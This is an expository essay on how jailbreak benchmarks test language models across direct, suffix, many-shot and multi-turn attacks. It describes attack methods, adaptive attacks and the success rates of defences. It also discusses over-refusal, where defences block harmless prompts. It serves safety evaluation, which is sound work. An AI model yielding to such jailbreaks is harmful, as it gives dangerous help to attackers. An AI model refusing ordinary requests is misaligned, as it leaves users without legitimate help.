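*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves this argument mathematically and tests ten defences on 91 tasks. The tests included 11,393 harmless requests for the same kinds of help that the attacker needed. No defence stopped the attacks without blocking more than 1% of these requests or more than 0.5% of unrelated ones. This is a harder test than the one by Brown and colleagues, whose harmless traffic wasn't chosen to match the attacks. Sun and colleagues conclude that providers must either use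 evidence from outside the requests, such as reliable links between accounts, or make new accounts costly. Strong identity checks would help, but would reduce privacy and make the service harder for honest users to access.

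## What benchmarks cover, and how they should cover all four formats

A benchmark is a shared set of requests, with rules for delivering them and scoring the replies, so that different people can test different models in the same way. The best-known jailbreak benchmarks deliver every request in a single message, so their scores don't measure how a model behaves over a conversation. These benchmarks also include almost no many-shot prompts.

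### Which formats existing benchmarks test

AdvBench is a list of 520 harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published with the first GCG suffixes in 2023. It contains no attacks, so researchers have to supply their own.

HarmBench, from early 2024, combines 510 harmful behaviours with 18 ways of eliciting them. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) sorts these methods into ten that search for an optimised string or prompt, five that use persuasion or deception, three that put the request in plain language and two that use images. The groups add up to 20, not 18, so some methods probably appear twice. In every case, the target answers a single message. HarmBench's "few-shot" method gives its examples to the model that writes the prompts, not the target, so it isn't a small many-shot attack.

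JailbreakBench, also from 2024 and partly by the researchers behind PAIR, covers optimised strings and persuasive prompts, again in single messages.

Versions 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark test only single messages. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* that version 0.7 leaves out conversations because the attacker adapts to earlier replies, which makes it hard to assign the attack to one category and to repeat the test under the same conditions. Version 0.7 also requires every prompt to fit exactly one category, so it excludes prompts that mix several techniques with none dominant. Excluding them makes results easier to interpret, but mixed prompts were the most successful attacks in the experiments by Wei and colleagues.

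Benchmarks of multi-turn conversations came later, and most test little else. MT-JailBench uses automated attackers, MultiBreak uses prepared scripts, and Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks uses recorded messages from professional testers. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents that run a simulated nuclear power plant, with attackers who send up to ten messages while posing as regulators, managers or suppliers.

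| Benchmark | Direct or reworded request | Adversarial suffix | Many-shot attack | Multi-turn attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Plain requests only | Researchers add their own | No | No |
| HarmBench | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| JailbreakBench | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| MLCommons | Yes, with a plain baseline | In scope if developed on other models | No category of its own | No |
| Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks | No | No | No | Yes, by people |
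| MT-JailBench | No | No | No | Yes, automated |
| MultiBreak | For comparison | No | No | Yes, scripted |
| NRT-Bench | One-message baseline | No | No | Yes, replayed |

The benchmarks mostly lack attacks, not requests, since researchers have already used HarmBench's requests in many-shot prompts and in conversations with human and automated attackers. None of these benchmarks covers attacks that split a task across separate chats. Covering them requires a test that links the chats.

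Developers also publish their own results in system cards, such as OpenAI's 2026 results for its fixed set of jailbreak prompts and Anthropic's results for single harmful messages. Readers can use these figures to follow one company's models over time, but not to compare companies. Results for single messages also can't predict how a model will respond to a conversation that escalates gradually.

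### An audit of 932 papers

In May 2026, Iyer and colleagues published a broader audit of what benchmarks test. They had a language model extract attacks from 932 papers on language model security, then merged duplicates, which left 2,521 distinct attacks. GCG appeared under 29 names in 376 papers, and AutoDAN under 11 names in 259. Anyone who counts names will overestimate how many kinds of attack exist, and may not notice that two studies tested the same one.

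Iyer and colleagues then crossed four targets with six techniques to make a grid of 24 cells. The targets include bypassing safety training and hijacking an agent's tools, and the techniques include persuasion and disguised wording. HarmBench and two prompt injection benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, together cover at most six cells (25%), or four if we exclude those that HarmBench covers only partly. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT cover no additional cells.

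The 25% figure weights every cell equally. If each cell is weighted by the number of known attack types it contains, coverage rises to about 80%. Iyer and colleagues prefer the lower figure, since a cell may contain few attacks only because researchers have neglected it. This reasoning is fair for security testing in general, but several empty cells have little to do with jailbreaks. One whole row covers attacks that slow a service down or increase its costs.

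A more basic limitation is that the audit does not classify attacks by delivery format. Its cells combine targets and techniques, and it groups multi-turn attacks with role play under deception and persuasion. HarmBench therefore gets full credit for persuasion even though it contains no conversations, and a benchmark could fill all 24 cells with single messages. Only eight of the 507 attack types in the underlying catalogue exploit in-context learning, the mechanism behind many-shot prompts.

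### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed test gives every model the same prepared prompts, while an adaptive test lets the attacker change the attack in response to the target or its defence. Defences that look strong against fixed attacks have often failed against adaptive ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) found this for most of the 12 defences it examined.

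Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, measured the difference on two small open models. They sent 300 HarmBench prompts once each, then gave an attacking model up to ten attempts at each of the same 300 behaviours. One defence they tested adds a safety reminder after the user's message. Another marks the message as data that the model shouldn't obey. The layered defence uses both and has the model check its own reply before releasing it.

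| Defence | Qwen2.5 7B, fixed | Qwen2.5 7B, ten attempts | Llama 3.1 8B, fixed | Llama 3.1 8B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Marking as data | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Llama, the fixed test showed no meaningful difference between the reminder and the marking, but with ten attempts the marking failed almost twice as often as the reminder. A developer who relied on the fixed test could easily have picked the weaker defence.

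Most of the increase came from making more attempts, not from learning from the model's replies. On a sample of 100 behaviours with Qwen, the fixed prompts succeeded on 33 without a defence and 11 against the layered defence. The adaptive attacker succeeded on 72 and 48. When the researchers hid the model's replies, so that the attacker knew only that each attempt had failed, it still succeeded on 70 and 41. An adaptive test therefore needs a control with the same number of attempts but no feedback, to separate the effect of adaptation from that of repetition.

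Some of the increase may also be judge error. Bayoumi and colleagues argue that using one classifier throughout keeps the comparisons fair, but the classifier had up to ten chances to raise a false alarm in the adaptive test and only one in the fixed test. A false-alarm rate of 1% per attempt couldn't explain a rise of 40 points, but it could explain much of the smallest rise, which was under eight points.

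Fixed tests are still useful because they take few resources to run, are repeatable, and produce scores that change with the model rather than the attacker. An adaptive score depends on the attacker's skill, and two research groups can implement the same attack very differently, as the conflicting results for Crescendo suggest. A benchmark should include a fixed part to track progress and an adaptive part to support any claim that a model is secure.

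Results from fixed conversations need particular caution. NRT-Bench replays 149 recorded attack sessions, and Lee and colleagues say this doesn't estimate the worst an adaptive attacker could do. Four leading models each lost control of a critical safety function in 8.7% to 12.1% of sessions. No session defeated all four models, but about a third defeated at least one.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the models have weaknesses that barely overlap. Chance could produce the same pattern. If four models each fail independently in one session in ten, at least one model will fail in 34% of sessions, and all four will fail in only one in 10,000. Replaying the sessions several times on each model would show whether it fails on the same sessions each time or on different ones.

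### The same requests in every format

A benchmark for all four formats should start from one set of requests and deliver each request in every format. The results then show which requests fail in which format, and differences in subject can't be mistaken for differences in delivery. The designers should fix the method for writing each version in advance and keep the versions that fail, since discarding weak conversations gives the multi-turn format an advantage.

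Part of this already exists in testing software. Shbita, Hind and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*, describe a tool that expanded 808 starting prompts into about 15,000 attacks, ranging from direct requests to conversations of up to 20 turns. They used it mainly for prompt injection, but the same approach would work for jailbreaks.

The main objection is that requests don't suit all formats equally. For example, a request for a single name can't be divided into steps the way a request for a long set of instructions can. Restricting the benchmark to requests that work in all four formats would leave out some that are dangerous in only one. A shared set of requests with a small extra set for each format would avoid this, as long as comparisons between formats use only the shared set.

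Every request also needs a plain version as a baseline. MLCommons calls the difference between results for plain requests and for attacks the "Resilience Gap", a measure it introduced in *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*. In version 1.0, Maple and colleagues found unsafe replies to 11.08% of plain requests and 18.65% of attacks, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

A benchmark should always report the rates of unsafe replies to plain requests and to attacks next to the gap between them, because the gap is misleading by itself. Suppose one model gives unsafe replies to 1% of plain requests and 10% of attacks, and another to 30% and 35%. The second has the smaller gap but is far less safe. Some gaps in version 1.0 were close to zero or negative. Attacks can make a model less likely to give unsafe replies, as they did with Llama 3.1 in *JailbreakRadar*, but judge errors could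 also produce such a result, and MLCommons plans to investigate with a better judge.

Evaluators should also try the plain request as many times as the attack, so that they don't mistake the effect of repetition for an effect of the format.

### Access, budget and several points on the curve

A benchmark should report what the attacker could see and control for each result. For example, if suffixes optimised on another model score 0% on a closed model, that shows only that they failed to transfer. For many-shot attacks and conversations, the benchmark should report whether the attacker could write the assistant's earlier replies or delete refusals from the history.

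The budget is harder to standardise. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose Security Cube, a framework that includes the average number of tokens used to attack one request. On Llama 3 8B, a fixed template that presents the request as code used about 900 tokens. PAIR used 74,000, the multi-turn attack ActorBreaker 82,000, and an attack that optimises a string 444,000. A budget of 82,000 tokens would allow one typical ActorBreaker attack or about 90 attempts with the template.

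No single unit of attack effort is fair to every format, so benchmarks should record tokens, messages, attempts and human time, and let readers choose the unit that fits the attacker they have in mind.

Benchmarks can also compare attacks by how much money they require. *AI Security Leaderboard*, the July 2026 comparison by Timm, Struppek and colleagues, aims to do this. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to find what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. The price of an attack is easy to understand and applies to every format. But it changes whenever a company changes its prices, and it can't easily reflect the attacker's skill or the risk of losing an account.

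Benchmarks should report success rates after different numbers of attempts, such as 1, 10 and 100. Suppose attack A succeeds on 10% of requests at the first attempt and 12% after a hundred, while attack B rises from 2% to 40%. A would rank first in a test with one attempt but second in a test with a hundred. Reporting all three rates takes almost no extra work, because a single run of 100 attempts provides them if the tester records when each request first succeeded.

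Reporting more numbers can make a benchmark harder to use. A buyer comparing ten models may ignore a page of curves, and a company can advertise whichever result looks best. Choosing one main attack budget in advance and publishing results for the others beside it reduces both problems.

### Judges that work in every format

Version 0.7 of the MLCommons benchmark described a method but reported no results, because its designers didn't yet know how reliable the judge was on each kind of attack. Maple and colleagues argue that average accuracy isn't enough, since a judge can do well overall and still misclassify the replies to one family of attacks. MLCommons had already warned that the judge errors in version 0.5 were too frequent for high-stakes decisions.

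A benchmark that covers all four formats can misjudge replies in more ways. A reply to a many-shot prompt may copy the style of the examples, and a conversation may spread the harmful answer over several replies. The judge therefore needs to see the whole conversation and the original request. Security Cube also defines success in terms of the original request, because the disguised version may no longer show what the attacker wanted.

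People should check a sample of the judge's decisions in each format. Security Cube measures the difference between the success rate people find and the rate the judge finds, but errors can cancel out in this measure. Suppose 20 of 100 replies are real successes, and the judge misses ten of them but wrongly counts ten others. Both rates are 20%, so the difference is zero, although half of the judge's successes are false. Security Cube also measures agreement on individual replies, which would reveal these errors.

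The sample that people check has to be larger when the attacker gets more attempts. If people check 100 failed attacks and find that the judge counted none of them as successes, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, ten failed attempts would produce at least one false alarm 26% of the time. Human labels are expensive, and labellers have to read harmful material, so a cheaper option is for people to check only the replies that the judge counts as successes. This catches the false alarms but not the successes the judge missed.

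For some tasks, a benchmark can score attacks without judging the model's text. In NRT-Bench, an attack succeeds when the simulated plant loses a critical safety function, which the simulator detects directly. This is more objective than judging text, but it works only where harm has a measurable outcome, and dangerous instructions have none until someone follows them.

### Harmless controls for each format

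Bayoumi and colleagues used XSTest to detect defences that work only by refusing too much. It contains 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones and 200 harmful counterparts. The layered defence increased refusals of safe prompts from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama, while refusals of the harmful prompts hardly changed. Most of the additional refusals came from the text added to the prompt and few from the check on the reply, so a developer might be able to keep the check, which is the more useful part, and refuse fewer safe prompts.

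XSTest consists of single short messages, so it would not show that a defence blocks every long prompt or flags every long conversation. Each format needs its own harmless controls. For many-shot prompts, the bookshop's chatbot could receive 200 sample exchanges about opening hours, followed by another question on the same topic. For optimised suffixes, it could receive an ordinary question with an order number and a tracking code attached, which a perplexity filter might wrongly flag as a suffix. For multi-turn conversations, a user could ask increasingly detailed questions about the history of detective fiction without ever approaching the secret.

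Harmless control prompts that closely resemble attacks exaggerate how often a model refuses ordinary users, who rarely write such prompts. Controls taken from everyday traffic may contain almost no difficult cases, so they can miss refusals of harmless requests that look like attacks. A benchmark that can include both kinds should report their results separately. People will also disagree about which borderline requests are harmless, so the labels need checking as much as the judge does.

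### The model and the system around it

A commercial chatbot may include safety instructions and filters as well as the model, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them. A benchmark should therefore report results with and without these safeguards where possible. The many-shot tests of GPT-5.6 Sol gave a result only for the model with its filters.

Testing the complete system also reveals faults in how its parts work together. The first version of the layered defence used a classifier to decide which prompts needed protection. The classifier labelled 116 of the 300 harmful HarmBench prompts safe, and those prompts accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Bayoumi and colleagues then removed the classifier and protected every prompt.

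Outside testers usually can't switch off a company's filters, so for closed models only the developer or an invited evaluator can provide the result without them. Developers have a reason to withhold that result, since it will look worse. It matters when a filter fails or when a company offers the same model through another service with different filters, though it arguably has little practical use if nobody can reach the bare model. Even with only one result, the benchmark should state which filters were active and on what date, because companies change them without changing the model's name.

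### An invented scorecard

Suppose a model is tested on 159 requests in each format, the number used in the MT-JailBench experiments. The figures in the table are invented, except for the ranges, which are calculated from the counts.

| Format | Successful requests | Attack success rate | 95% range | Harmless controls refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 2 | 1% | 0.3–4.5% | 3% |
| Adversarial suffix | 3 | 2% | 0.6–5.4% | 4% |
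| Many-shot attack | 8 | 5% | 2.6–9.6% | 60% |
| Multi-turn attack | 40 | 25% | 19–32% | 5% |

The average success rate is (1 + 2 + 5 + 25) / 4 = 8.25%. A reader who sees only that number will not learn that multi-turn conversations succeed on 25% of requests. The average would also fall if the benchmark added more tests that the model passes. Four more tests at 1% each would lower it to 4.6% without any change to the model.

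A model with a low average attack success rate can still be vulnerable to particular attacks. In Security Cube's tests, 13 attacks against OpenAI's o1-mini had an average success rate of 16.8%, one of the lowest averages. The individual rates ranged from 0% to 68.5%, and the multi-turn attack succeeded 53% of the time.

An attacker can choose the best format for each request, so the highest success rate among the formats is more informative than the average. The share of requests that succeed in at least one format is more informative still. In the invented example, that share is between 25% (if every request that succeeded in another format also succeeded in conversation) and 33% (if no request succeeded in more than one format). Only a benchmark that tests the same requests in every format can give the exact figure.

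The usual approximation for the margin of error on the 25% is:

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 159) = 0.067

This is about 7 percentage points in either direction. Halving it would take four times as many requests, or 636. The approximation is poor for very small counts, so the table uses the Wilson interval, which Bayoumi and colleagues also use. The ranges for direct requests and suffixes overlap almost completely, so the scorecard gives no reason to think the suffix helped. The ranges also don't account for any mistakes by the judge.

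The model resisted 95% of many-shot attacks, but the last column shows that it also refused 60% of harmless prompts with many examples. It may simply be refusing long prompts, which would make it of little use to people who give it long lists of examples for legitimate work.

### Three proposals compared

MLCommons, Security Cube and Cisco each solve part of the problem.

| Proposal | Formats | Main result | Most useful feature | Main weakness for comparing formats |
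|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons | Single messages | Gap between plain and attacked requests | Plain baseline for each request | No conversations |
| Security Cube | Mostly single messages, with one multi-turn attack | Success rate, stability, transfer and cost | Several measures for each attack | Too few attacks in some formats |
| Cisco | Single messages and conversations | A success rate for each format | Attention to gaps between formats | Different prompts in each format |

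MLCommons has the strictest classification. It defines each category by how the prompt works and fixes the rules before testing, so a change in scores is less likely to reflect a change in the mix of attacks. These strict rules also exclude multi-turn conversations. A future version could include them by classifying each conversation by the procedure that produced it and accepting that the messages will differ between models.

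Security Cube also measures properties that a success rate misses, including how evenly an attack's successes are spread over the ten models tested. ActorBreaker and the string-optimising attack have similar average success rates, 61% and 58%. But ActorBreaker succeeded at least 25% of the time on every model, while the string-optimising attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on six models and at most 5% on the other four. A developer would need to know which of those two groups a new model belongs to.

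Its stability score is useful only alongside the success rate. Xu and colleagues define the score so that a lower value means a more consistent attack. The published values for single questions match the standard deviation of ten yes-or-no results, √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the success rate. An attack that always fails gets a perfect score of 0, and a score of 0.3 can mean either one or nine successes in ten attempts.

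The defence results show why a benchmark should cover several formats, with at least two different attacks in each. For each of 11 attacks on Mistral 7B, a filter that reads the model's internal activations stopped at least 96% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. It stopped only 32% of such attempts from ActorBreaker and 20% from Multijail, a single-message attack that translates requests into other languages. A test without these two attacks would have made the filter look almost perfect. One multi-turn attack is also too few, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked nearly immune to X-Teaming but not to Crescendo.

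Cisco used the same testing software and the same sets of prompts for all 15 models in its May 2026 report. Conley and Chang propose that companies manually review any model whose single-turn and multi-turn attack success rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. This simple rule would have selected eight of the 15 models. It would have missed Claude Opus 4.5, whose attack success rate was five times as high in conversations, and it would miss any model that does equally badly in both formats. Adding a maximum success rate for either format would catch models that do badly in both.

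### Cost, ageing and release

Testing all four formats takes a lot of compute but is feasible. In Bayoumi and colleagues' experiments, attacking one behaviour took about four minutes on a consumer graphics card, and the eight full adaptive runs took about 165 hours. At Security Cube's rates, running PAIR on 159 requests would use about 12 million tokens, and the string-optimising attack would use about 71 million. One 70,000-token many-shot prompt per request would use about 11 million. More resistant models would require more compute, because attacks that stop at the first success would run for longer.

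Human testers cost far more than any of these. A sensible compromise is to run automated attacks on the whole set and have people attack a random sample of the requests. If people succeed much more often than the automated attacks on that sample, the automated results overstate the model's safety.

Public prompts become less useful over time. Bayoumi and colleagues first tried AdvBench and JailbreakBench, but the undefended models gave harmful answers to only 0.7% and 2.2% of the prompts, which left almost nothing for a defence to improve. Both models are small and date from 2024. A low rate of harmful answers on these sets is therefore weak evidence that a newer model is secure.

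Developers may also train on public prompts, either deliberately or because the prompts appear in text collected from the internet. Xu and colleagues ran two more checks and concluded that exposure to HarmBench alone couldn't explain why newer models resisted their attacks better. Keeping some prompts secret tests for this more directly, because a model that does much better on the public prompts than on the secret ones has probably learned them.

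Replacing old prompts can also make scores hard to compare, since the new prompts may be more difficult. Testers can measure the change in difficulty by running both sets on several models. MLCommons plans regular updates, and its rule that new categories must not rearrange old ones should help keep results comparable.

Benchmark designers also have to decide how much to publish. MLCommons withholds the exact attack strings and recommends controlled access for auditors and other qualified users. Bayoumi and colleagues similarly share the 664 attacks that defeated their defended models with researchers on request. They judge the additional risk small, partly because only 7% of the attacks that beat a defended Qwen also worked on Llama with the same defence when each was tried once. This low transfer rate also makes the collection less useful as a fixed test for other models.

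When a benchmark keeps its prompts secret, outsiders can't check whether the prompts are realistic, whether the judge scored the responses correctly or whether a company received easier prompts. Version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark also anonymised the models, so readers couldn't use it to compare products. A benchmark can avoid much of this problem by publishing its rules, the judge's error rates, the results for every format and harmless examples of each attack. Independent auditors can inspect the harmful prompts under controlled access.
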